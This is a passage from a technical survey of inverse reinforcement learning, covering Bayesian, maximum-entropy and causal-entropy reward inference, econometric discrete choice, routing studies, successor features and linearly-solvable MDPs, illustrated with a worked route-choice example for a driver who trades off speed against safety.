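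An apprentice can act on a posterior by planning with the average reward. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. Suppose an observer knows only that the driver always takes C. The driver puts weight p on speed and 1 − p on safety, and the observer considers every p from 1/4 to 3/4 equally likely. The average p is 1/2, which makes the new route D, with totals (1, 6), worth 3.5 and C worth 3. The apprentice recommends D, as the margin method did. But with the posterior, the observer can also calculate a 30% chance that D is worse than C. This happens when p is above 0.6, as it is for the driver with weights (1, 0.4).

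The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their sampler changes the reward one small step at a time and keeps the current optimal policy until another action becomes better, which avoids planning from scratch at every step. However, they treat the number that makes the action probabilities sum to one as a constant, although it depends on the reward. Taken literally, the resulting posterior favours large rewards, because adding the same amount to every state's reward raises every Q* without changing any choice. Their proof that the sampler converges quickly also treats this number as a constant.

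They tested the method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent. One agent stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and the policies based on them lost less reward.

### The most random match

The Bayesian model can give equally good routes different probabilities when they split at different points. Suppose the road first divides into route A and a shared road, which later forks into B and C. If all three routes are equally good, A gets a probability of 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each, because at the first junction the model compares A only with the best continuation of the shared road. On the return trip, where the junctions come in a different order, the probabilities can differ. Ziebart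 and colleagues call this label bias, a term from models that label text sequences. This bias can even make the best route less probable than a worse one.

They avoided it by assigning probabilities to whole routes. Like Abbeel and Ng, they required the average feature totals to match the demonstrator's. Many mixtures of routes can satisfy this condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed this principle in 1957 to avoid assuming anything beyond the known facts.

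Suppose the driver has a fourth option, a moderate route M with totals of (2, 2). To match (2.5, 2.5), the apprentice must take C half the time, but it can divide the other half in many ways, such as taking only M or splitting it equally between A and B. In the maximum-entropy mixture, the apprentice takes A, B and M one-sixth of the time each, because they have the same sum of speed and safety and the required totals give no reason to prefer one of them.

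The general solution comes from a Lagrangian, the standard tool for maximising a function under constraints. It attaches a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint. Write φ(ζ) for the feature totals of route ζ and μ_E for the demonstrator's average totals:

```
maximise     −Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ)
subject to   Σ p(ζ) φ(ζ) = μ_E    (multipliers w, one per feature)
             Σ p(ζ) = 1           (multiplier c)

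set each derivative to zero:   −log p(ζ) − 1 + w·φ(ζ) + c = 0
solve for p:                   p(ζ) = exp( w·φ(ζ) ) / Z
```

Z is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all routes. The multipliers w serve as reward weights, although the problem was stated without a reward. They also measure how the highest attainable entropy changes with the demonstrator's average feature totals. If the average speed total rises slightly, that entropy falls by the speed weight for each unit of the rise.

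An observer who starts from the last line and looks for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable gets the same answer. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to the weights is

```
gradient  =  demonstrator's feature totals  −  model's feature totals
```

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the totals match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-probability is concave in the weights, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

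The driver who takes A, B and C with frequencies 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 chooses C twice as often as A or B. The log-ratios are therefore 3·w_safety − w_speed = log 2 and 3·w_speed − w_safety = log 2, so both weights are 0.347. The exponentiated scores of A, B and C are then 4, 4 and 8, which are proportional to the frequencies.

The method also works for the driver whose weights margin methods estimated as (1, 1) instead of (1, 0.4). If this driver chooses with maximum-entropy probabilities, 100 trips will typically include about 43 along A, 4 along B and 53 along C. Fitting those counts gives weights of 1.00 and 0.40, and with these weights a navigation system correctly keeps the driver on C when D opens. The driver's inconsistency helps, because a perfectly consistent driver would have taken C every time and revealed only a range of possible weights.

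Behaviour now also gives information about the scale of the weights. Doubling them leaves the best route unchanged but makes the driver take it more often. For the first driver, the probabilities change from 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If the driver never takes B, no finite weights fit exactly, because every route has a positive probability in the model. The fitted weights then grow without limit unless the observer adds a prior or a penalty. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the feature totals leads to an L1 penalty.

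### Randomness in the world

When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the entropy of whole paths includes randomness in the outcomes as well as in the agent's choices. The 2008 paper used an approximation in which a path's probability is proportional to exp(w·φ) times the probability of its random events. Suppose one road is always worth 0 and another is worth 2 on clear days and −2 in traffic jams, with equal odds. The approximation gives the risky road a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.76 and the safe road a weight of 1, so it predicts that the driver takes the risky road 79% of the time, even though both roads are worth the same on average. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias.

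Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected it by counting only the randomness of the actions. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. In the notation of a discounted decision process, the policy that maximises it while matching the feature totals is

```
Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)
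V(s)   = log Σ over a  exp Q(s,a)
π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )
```

This follows from the Lagrangian, which for fixed multipliers w is the total reward w·φ plus the total entropy, up to a constant. In each state s, the agent chooses action probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)Q(s,a) plus the entropy of q. Setting the derivatives to zero makes q(a) proportional to exp Q(s,a). Substituting this back gives the maximum, log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the state's value V(s) and is used to compute Q in earlier states.

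This is the soft-optimal policy. The equations are Bellman's with the maximum over actions replaced by a smooth version. The soft value is at least the highest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. In the risky-road example, both roads have a soft Q of 0, so the policy chooses each with probability 1/2.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that this policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actions. The worst case is taken over all behavior with the same feature totals, so the guarantee depends on choosing features whose totals capture the relevant regularities.

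They tested the method on hovering a simulated helicopter. The demonstrations were five flights of 100 steps, made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller, since no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The maximum-entropy cost function gave a controller that did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. For quadratic costs like this one, the theory guarantees a controller at least as good as the demonstrations.

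### One round of learning

A problem with many steps has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's feature totals with one pass backwards from the destination and one pass forwards from the start. In the earlier example, where the road splits into A and a shared road leading to B and C, the driver's average totals are (2.5, 2.5) and the weights start at (0, 0).

1. Going backwards, all three routes score 0. The later fork has a soft value of log(1 + 1) = 0.69, so at the first junction A is worth 0 and the shared road 0.69.
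2. These values give the policy. The driver takes A with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and at the fork chooses B or C with probability 1/2 each.
3. Going forwards, multiplying the probabilities gives each route 1/3. There is no label bias, because the value of the shared road counts both of its continuations. The model's average totals are (2.33, 2.33).
4. The gradient is (2.5, 2.5) − (2.33, 2.33) = (0.17, 0.17). With a step size of 0.4, the new weights are (0.067, 0.067).

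The rounds continue until the weights settle at (0.347, 0.347). The exponentiated value is then 4 + 8 = 12 for the fork and 4 for A, so the driver takes A with probability 4/16, as observed.

Learning is slow with this step size because each round near the solution removes only about a fifth of the remaining error. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, as in Kakade's method, is much faster, taking the weights from 0 to 0.375 in one round and to 0.347 in the next. The plain method cannot use a step size above 0.5, because the balance between speed and safety would then overshoot by more each round.

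### What the Fisher matrix measures

Kakade used the Fisher matrix to measure how far a change in parameters moves the policy. In reward inference, it also measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and so how precisely the data determine the weights. For a single choice, it is the covariance matrix of the features under the model. For the driver with frequencies 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, it is the matrix from Kakade's section, with 2.25 on the diagonal and −1.75 elsewhere.

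Its eigenvalues give the curvature in two independent directions. One direction raises the speed weight and lowers the safety weight by the same amount, and the other raises both together. With n independent trips, the standard error in each direction is about 1/√(n × curvature).

| Change in the weights | Curvature | Standard error after 100 trips | Trips needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
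| Speed up, safety down (the trade-off) | 4 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Both up together (the common scale) | 0.5 | 0.14 | 800 |

The data determine the trade-off much better than the common scale because A and B are so different. A small shift towards speed makes A noticeably more common and B noticeably rarer. The common scale affects only the choice between C, whose features sum to 6, and the other two routes, whose features sum to 4. An observer can learn a lot from a bad option that the driver usually avoids. Adding a route with totals of (0, 0) would raise the curvature for the common scale from 0.5 to 1.16, although the driver would take that route only once in 17 trips.

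The same interpretation holds over many steps. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the curvature equals β times the Fisher matrix of whole trajectories, where β is the weight on the entropy bonus. At each step, the curvature depends on how much an action changes the long-run total of each feature, compared with the policy's average. If no action changes these totals in some direction, the curvature in that direction is zero and behaviour cannot reveal that combination of weights.

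### The same model in econometrics

Economists had reached this model two decades earlier. In 1973 Daniel McFadden analysed single choices by people who always take the best option but care about things the researcher cannot see. John Rust extended the approach to sequences of choices in 1987, creating what economists call dynamic discrete choice. The agent's reward for an action is w·φ(s,a) plus a private shock, drawn afresh for each action at each step. Only the agent sees the shocks, before choosing, so its consistent choices look random to the researcher.

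Economists usually assume that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)), up to a shift. Kang (2026) derives the soft-optimal policy from this assumption in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Adding a shock to each Q gives independent Gumbel variables. The probability that all of them lie below x is the product of their individual probabilities, so their maximum also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σ exp Q. The mean of this maximum is therefore the soft value V. A similar calculation shows that the probability that action a has the largest total is exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions.

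If the shocks have unit scale and zero mean, and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the two models share the same equations and predict the same behaviour, so data on states and actions cannot distinguish them. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) approaches this link from machine learning. It assumes that drivers follow a deterministic optimal policy with partly unobserved rewards, derives maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case, and applies the model to trips in a large Brazilian city.

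The interpretation still affects how the result should be used. At the fitted weights, A and B are each worth 1.39 to the driver and C is worth 2.08. If the trips along A and B are mistakes, the driver's own choices earn 1.73 on average, and a navigation system that always sends the driver along C helps. If those trips reflect private reasons, such as an errand along the way, free choice is worth log 16 = 2.77 and the same system does harm. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would value randomness for its own sake, and prefer the explanation based on unobserved rewards.

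Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has two loops. The outer loop tries different sets of weights, and the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each set. The inner loop usually needs only a few steps, but the computing time for each step grows with the cube of the number of states.

In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the repeated solving. They estimated the agent's policy directly from how often it took each action in the data. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so with a linear reward it splits into pieces that do not depend on the weights:

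```
Q(s,a) = w·M(s,a) + e(s,a)
```

M(s,a) is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s, and e(s,a) is the expected discounted entropy of later choices. With K features, the researcher solves K + 1 systems of linear equations once, then finds w with an ordinary regression for choices among several options.

At the later fork, the driver takes B one time in three and C two times in three, so the expected totals from the fork are (2, 3.33) and the entropy of the choice is 0.64. At the first junction, the researcher compares w·(4, 0) for A with w·(2, 3.33) + 0.64 for the shared road. At weights of (0.347, 0.347), these equal 1.39 and 2.48, the soft values from the backward pass. The numbers 2, 3.33 and 0.64 stay the same for every trial value of w.

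This shortcut loses some precision because errors in the estimated policy carry over into M and e. In 2002, Víctor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced the problem by using the fitted weights to update the policy and repeating the procedure. Rawat and Rust explain that the repetition, if it converges, gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested method. A more recent version by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt estimates M and e by temporal-difference learning from observed transitions, so the researcher does not need to model how states change.

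Machine-learning researchers infer rewards mostly to train agents, while economists infer them to predict responses to policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, with too little variation to estimate the effect of a cut directly. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

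### How quickly the error falls

Earlier analyses of inverse reinforcement learning, including Syed and Schapire's, gave error bounds that shrink as 1/√n with n demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a 1/n rate for linear rewards and soft-optimal policies. It applies to two quantities:

- the squared error in the weights, with each direction multiplied by its curvature;
- the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the fitted model predicts trajectories than the best model with the same features.

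The first of these is a squared error, so the error in the weights themselves shrinks as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. For the driver, the curvature-weighted squared error averages about 2/n, and the trade-off and the common scale each contribute 1/n. The weighting hides the fact that the standard error of the common scale is nearly three times that of the trade-off.

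The theorem assumes a finite number of steps, bounded features and weights, and independent demonstrations. It also requires a positive entropy bonus and positive curvature in every direction, so that each combination of weights affects behaviour. It needs enough demonstrations, and more as the smallest curvature shrinks. The expert does not need to be soft-optimal for any linear reward, and the demonstrations do not need to cover every state. If no linear reward fits, the weights converge at this rate to the best available approximation, which may still be poor.

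When actions have deterministic outcomes and the model is correct, no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights, and the bounds match up to logarithmic factors. When outcomes are random, maximum entropy and maximum likelihood agree with unlimited data but differ in a finite sample, because the chance outcomes in the demonstrations do not average out. Matching feature totals is still a convex problem, but maximum likelihood generally is not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible accuracy in this case.

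The fast rate also does not imply that lost reward falls as 1/n, because the fitted policy reproduces the average feature totals in the sample, and a sample average typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. The result is theoretical, with no experiments.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to model how people choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions. They described each route with 22 features, which were totals such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They discarded about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, circular or noisy. They then fitted the feature weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested the models on the other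 7,403.

| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian-style action model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Bayesian-style action model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's 78.8% is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust describe it as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths. It predicted at least 90% of the route on just over half the trips. Most of the improvement over maximum margin planning came from replacing the margin with probabilities, and removing label bias added about one percentage point of distance. The advantage over the action model was clearer in the probabilities, where the maximum-entropy model gave the routes drivers took about 2.9 times as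 much probability, on a geometric average.

### Routing in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* uses a road graph with 200 million states and treats the earlier methods as settings of a single algorithm. From each point on a demonstrated route, the model chooses the first H steps randomly, with soft-optimal probabilities, and then follows the best path to the destination. H = 0 gives maximum margin planning, and H = 1 gives Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. An unlimited H gives maximum entropy, while a moderate H saves computation.

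The researchers compared the methods in a smaller set of cities, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. With a linear reward, the results for car trips were:

| Method | Correct routes |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% |
| Bayesian | 45.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% |
| Adjustable H | 45.5% |

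Maximum margin planning did slightly worse than penalties that engineers had set by hand, and all the probabilistic methods did better. Label bias made almost no difference, unlike in Pittsburgh. The choice of reward mattered more than the choice among probabilistic methods. A sparse linear reward raised maximum margin planning to 48.5% and maximum entropy to 49.2%, and adding a neural network brought the best method to 50.3%. With the sparse linear reward, maximum entropy predicted the right route more often but gave some real routes extremely low probabilities, which raised the average negative log-probability of the routes drivers took from 4.4 to 26.7.

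Worldwide, the final model predicted 49.6% of car routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for travel time plus penalties, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in some regions, the improvement was 24.1%.

Inferring a reward instead of a policy made the system practical to run. A policy would need separate action probabilities for every destination, but a road segment's reward is the same wherever the trip ends, so Google can compute it once, store it and answer requests with a fast path search. A linear reward also allows an exact simplification of the map. When a segment has only one way out, the researchers merge it with the next and add their feature vectors. The merged segment's reward then equals the sum of the two original rewards, which would be only approximately true if the reward were nonlinear.

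## Reusing values when the weights change, 1993 to 2026

Google's router can plan each trip from scratch because path search is fast, but planning is often much slower. An agent's preferences can also change while its environment stays the same. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a factory with stable production lines and volatile prices. If the reward is linear, a change in prices changes only the weights w. The value of a fixed policy π is w·μ(π), so its feature totals μ(π) can be reused with the new weights. However, the best policy may change, and the optimal value for a sum of two weight vectors is generally not the sum of their optimal values.

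### From successor states to successor features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, described each state by the states that follow it. The successor representation of a state lists the expected number of visits to every state, with later visits counting for less. For a fixed policy, these lists are the rows of (I − γP)⁻¹, the matrix in Ng and Russell's theorem. On the road with the motorway exit, a driver who takes the exit has these rows when γ = 0.9:

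| Starting from | North lane | South lane | Motorway | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North lane | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| South lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

As in that theorem, multiplying a row by the states' rewards gives the value of the starting state. The rows also differ between the two lanes, which the single motorway feature did not distinguish. Dayan argued that a learner should generalise between two states to the extent that their successors are similar, and showed that temporal-difference methods can learn such a representation from experience.

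With a million states, each row has a million entries. Barreto and colleagues therefore count features instead of states. The successor features ψ (a different quantity from Kakade's compatible features, which share the letter) satisfy a Bellman equation in which φ takes the place of the reward:

```
ψ^π(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ψ^π(s′,π(s′))
Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w
```

Multiplying both sides of the first line by w verifies the second. The result is the ordinary Bellman equation for a policy with reward w·φ, and that equation has only one solution. Successor features are the totals M(s,a) from the econometric shortcut, and any method for learning values can learn them. The feature expectations μ(π) are the same totals for one starting point, whereas ψ gives them for every state and first action.

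When the reward changes, the agent needs only the new w, which it can estimate by regressing the rewards it receives on the features. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that stores the expected discounted count of each possible feature vector. The new reward can then be any function of the features, not just a linear one, but the agent must keep one number per feature vector instead of one per feature.

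### Generalised policy improvement

Suppose an agent has stored the totals of routes A = (4,0) and B = (0,4), and the weights become (1,1). Both routes are now worth 4. If the agent can only choose between these stored routes, it gets 4, although route C = (3,3) would give 6.

Generalised policy improvement does more than pick a plan. In every state, the agent evaluates each action under each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in that table:

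```
π(s) = the action a that maximises  max over i of  ψ^πᵢ(s,a)·w
```

If the stored values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. Let Qmax(s,a) be the highest stored value of action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a, chooses its next action by the new policy, and then receives the Qmax value of that next action as its remaining return. The total is at least Qmax(s,a), because the new policy's choice has a Qmax value at least as high as that of any stored policy's choice. Each further step under the new policy leaves the total the same or higher, and the total converges to the new policy's value. Barreto and colleagues prove that if each stored value is off by at most ε, the new policy falls short of the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1−γ).

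Whether this finds route C depends on the map. It does if all three routes leave from one junction, because the stored successor features cover every first action, including C, and the agent has no later choices to make. C then scores 6, and the agent takes it.

Now suppose C starts from a side road. At the first junction the driver can take A, B or the side road, and from the side road the driver can take C or cut across to A or B. Cutting across lowers the total slightly, to (3.8, 0) for A and (0, 3.8) for B. The stored policy for speed would cut across to A, since 3.8 is higher than C's speed score of 3, and the stored policy for safety would cut across to B. At weights (1,1), the side road therefore scores only 3.8 at the first junction, while A and B score 4. The agent takes A or B and never reaches the side road, where it would have chosen C. It misses C because the table allows for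 only one departure from the stored policies, and reaching C requires two.

A second theorem limits such losses when each stored policy is optimal for some earlier weights. Suppose w_j are the stored weights closest to the new weights w. With exact values,

```
loss  ≤  2/(1−γ) × φ_max × ‖w − w_j‖
```

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The reason is that changing the weights from w_j to w changes any policy's value by at most φ_max‖w − w_j‖/(1−γ). In the worst case, the old policy loses that much and the new optimum gains that much, which gives the factor of 2. For the driver the bound is loose. The quantity φ_max/(1−γ) cannot be smaller than the length of C's totals, which is 4.24, and (1,1) is at a distance of 1 from (1,0), so the bound is at least 8.5. The actual loss is 2.

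In line with the bound, Barreto and colleagues propose storing a new policy only if its weights are far enough from all those already stored. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) addresses which policies to store. If the library contains a best policy for every choice of weights (a convex coverage set), generalised policy improvement gives an optimal policy for any linear reward. In the driver example, adding C is enough to complete such a set.

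Real rewards may not be exactly linear in the features, but *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that guarantees are still possible. If the reward differs from a linear one by at most r at each step, the bound grows by at most 2r/(1−γ), the same penalty as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

### Transfer experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested successor features in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up objects of three classes on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters set a new task by drawing a reward for each class at random between −1 and 1, for 250 tasks in all. Another method that reused all its old policies earned about twice as much reward per task as plain Q-learning, and successor features earned more than twice as much as that method.

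In one version, the agent collected data by Q-learning during the first 20 tasks and learned its features from that data. This version reached good performance faster than one whose features predicted the reward perfectly. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features gave a denser learning signal because they were active almost everywhere.

In their second test, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach any of 12 targets but trained on only four. Its performance on the other eight improved during training, although it had no specialised policy for them. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had supplied a feature for each test task.

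Later methods, called universal successor features, replace the library with a single neural network that takes the weights as an input. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as one of the most popular frameworks for zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent must perform a new task without further training. For weights z, the policy takes the action a that maximises ψ(s,a,z)·z, where ψ is the network's output. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that this policy is optimal for every reward in the span of the features if the network is exact. An exact network is hard to achieve because the best policy's feature totals jump wherever a change in the weights makes a different policy best.

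Successor features also assume that the environment does not change, because ψ depends on the dynamics. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) adds a description of the dynamics to the network's inputs. On small grids with random outcomes, the new method's action values had a substantially lower average error than those of an earlier universal network trained on the same four environments, whose average error was 0.131. The test gave the agent the true weights and dynamics, so it did not measure whether an agent could work them out itself.

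### Problems whose optimal solutions combine

The maximum in the Bellman equation prevents optimal values from being added. Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) introduced a class of problems in which a change of variable removes the maximum.

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, starts from passive dynamics p(s′|s), which describe how the state moves if the agent does nothing. Instead of choosing from a list of actions, the agent chooses the next state's probabilities u(s′|s) directly. It pays a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between u and p, which is the average of log(u/p) under u. There is no discounting, and each run ends on reaching a terminal state. Todorov minimises costs; in terms of rewards, the equations are

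```
V(s)  = R(s) + max over u of  Σ u(s′|s) [ V(s′) − log( u(s′|s)/p(s′|s) ) ]
      = R(s) + log Σ p(s′|s) exp V(s′)

z(s)  = exp R(s) × Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)          where z(s) = exp V(s)
u*(s′|s)  is proportional to  p(s′|s) z(s′)
```

The step from the first line to the second is the same maximisation that produced the soft-optimal policy, with p as an extra factor. Taking exponentials then gives an equation linear in z, which Todorov calls the desirability. He points out that finding z takes about half a step of policy iteration, since the agent solves one set of linear equations and never has to improve a policy and start again. When the task was to drive a car up a hill, his method was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration.

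*Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) uses the linear form to run value iteration on encrypted data, because it removes the usual minimum over actions and leaves only additions and multiplications.

Linearity also means that solutions can be combined. Suppose several problems differ only in the reward for ending in each terminal state. If the exponentiated terminal rewards of a new problem are a weighted sum of those of the old problems, then its z is the same weighted sum of the old z's in every state. Its optimal policy is also a mixture of the old optimal policies, in proportions that vary by state.

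### Mixing is not adding

This does not add rewards, though it is easily mistaken for a way of doing so. In the earlier example, the road splits into A and a shared road leading to B and C. A passive driver tosses a coin at each junction and receives the whole reward on arrival. A, B and C are worth 4, 0 and 3 to a driver who wants only speed, and 0, 4 and 3 to one who wants only safety. At the first junction, z is 32.6 for the first driver and 19.2 for the second.

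Averaging the two solutions gives z = 25.9. This is the exact solution for a driver who values A and B at log(½e⁴ + ½e⁰) = 3.33 each and C at 3. A driver who cares about both features at full weight values A, B and C at 4, 4 and 6, which is a different problem.

| Problem | Value of ends A, B, C | Probability of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Passive driver | none | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Half-and-half mixture of the two solutions | 3.33, 3.33, 3 | 0.54, 0.27, 0.19 |
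| Both features at full weight | 4, 4, 6 | 0.19, 0.10, 0.71 |

Mixing exponentials behaves like "either speed or safety" because the larger exponential dominates the sum, so route C, the compromise, is the least likely choice. At the first junction, the mixed policy is 63% the speed driver's and 37% the safety driver's. On the shared road, the proportions become 22% and 78% because that road no longer leads to A. Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* gives a physical example in which an arm driven by a mix of the controllers for reaching two targets settles on one of them during the movement.

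The agent can handle any terminal rewards by storing one solution per terminal state. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) collects these solutions in a table M with a row for each non-terminal state and a column for each terminal one. Then z = My, where y lists the exponentiated terminal rewards. If driving itself carries no reward, the row for the first junction is (½, ¼, ¼). For weights (1,1), y is (e⁴, e⁴, e⁶), so z = 141.8 and the driver takes C 71% of the time, even though the agent has not stored a policy that prefers C.

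Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, had developed a more general version, default features, which assumes that the exponentiated terminal reward is linear in given features. They compared it with successor features in a four-room grid with four goals whose rewards kept changing. Default features immediately gave the optimal policy, allowing for the penalty, while successor features gave a policy guaranteed only to do as well as the stored ones. When Esterhuysen and Jonsson repeated the test, their table performed about as well as default features and better than successor features, regardless of the number of stored policies.

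Tse and colleagues caution that successor features were designed for a different setting. M and the default features already contain the rewards of all non-terminal states, so if the driver earns speed and safety along the way, every new w changes those rewards and the agent must solve the linear equations again. Successor features can handle a change of reward in any state, with the weaker guarantee. Exponentials of large negative rewards can also become too small for a computer to represent accurately.

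A true sum of rewards corresponds to multiplying policies. *PoEM* (2026) considers a model that produces a whole output in one choice, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the optimal policy is

```
new policy  is proportional to  reference × Π ( old policy k / reference )^(weight k)
```

This holds exactly if each old policy is optimal for its own reward. For the driver, the products of whole-route probabilities give the last row of the table. Multiplying the policies separately at each junction wrongly puts A at 12% instead of 19%, because the probabilities at the first junction already include each old driver's plans for the fork.

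### What the restrictions rule out

Todorov lists the conditions that make the equation linear. The control cost must be a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes the quadratic energy cost in continuous problems. He considers this sensible and not very restrictive. The more serious condition is that control and noise must be able to cause the same transitions. The agent can change the probability of anything random, so if the state includes the weather, the driver can make rain less likely by incurring a control cost. Noise and control cost are also coupled, since even small deviations have a high control cost in a nearly deterministic world. Discounting makes the equation non-linear again.

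Todorov also approximated ordinary problems, in which the agent chooses from a list of actions. He chose state costs and passive dynamics so that each original action kept its original cost, solved the resulting linear problem, and replaced each optimal control u with the nearest original action. On a machine-repair problem with 100 states, this policy's cost was 0.9% above the optimum, while a random policy's was 64% above. He had no general bound on the error.

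### Inference and policy gradients in the linear class

The same structure makes reward inference easier. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) assumes that the observer knows the passive dynamics and sees transitions made by an optimal agent. The formula for u* gives the probability of each transition in terms of V alone, and the log-probability of the data is concave in V. The observer fits V directly, then computes the reward from the linear equation without planning. With enough data, the answer is unique. Maximum-entropy inference is the special case with uniform passive dynamics, but it fits the reward, so it must solve the planning problem in every round. On grid worlds it gave the same result but took about 20 times as long.

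The observer's inference is unique only for a given assumption about the passive dynamics. In the last row of the table, the driver takes C 3.7 times as often as A. If a passive driver would take A twice as often as C, the observer infers that C is worth 2 more than A. If a passive driver would take all three routes equally often, the observer infers a difference of only 1.3 from the same behaviour.

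Todorov's *Policy gradients in linearly-solvable MDPs* (2010) carries over Kakade's result that regression weights give the natural gradient. Kakade's regression needs features of states and actions because the policy gradient depends on the advantages, but in the linear class features of states are enough. The policy is proportional to p(s′|s) exp(−w·f(s′)), where w are now the policy's parameters. If r are the weights of a fit to the expected future cost using the same features f, the natural gradient of the average cost is w − r. An ordinary least-squares fit gives the wrong r, so Todorov derived a correction that uses a second set of features, f minus its expected value at the next step.

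The gradient is zero when w = r, which means the policy already acts on its own fitted costs. Moving down the gradient with a step size of 1 replaces w with r, which is a step of policy iteration. With Kakade's log-linear policies, reaching the greedy policy took an infinitely long step. In a test with 2,601 states and 25 features, the method converged in about 10 evaluations of the cost and gradient, but it needed around 2,500 samples for each. A method that directly reduced the error in the Bellman equation needed 400.

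## Proofs about linear values and natural gradients, 2019 to 2026

Todorov reduced the computation needed for planning by restricting the problem. From about 2019, theorists returned to ordinary Markov decision processes and asked how much must be linear to guarantee that a learner can find a good policy. They also worked out how quickly Kakade's natural gradient finds one. They usually call an algorithm efficient if the number of trials and the computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the number of features d, the number of steps H in a trial, and 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss of reward. A method that needs 2^d trials is impractical even with 50 features, because it would need about 10^15 trials.

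### Four degrees of linearity

The strongest assumption is the linear MDP, which can be written as

```
R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)          P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·m(s′)
```

Each next state s′ has its own unknown vector m(s′). The expected value of any function V of the next state is φ(s,a) · Σ m(s′)V(s′), which is linear in φ even if V is not. An optimistic learner explores by adding a bonus to the value of actions whose features are rare in its data. The bonus is nonlinear in the features, but one Bellman update makes the total linear again, so the learner can keep fitting values by least squares.

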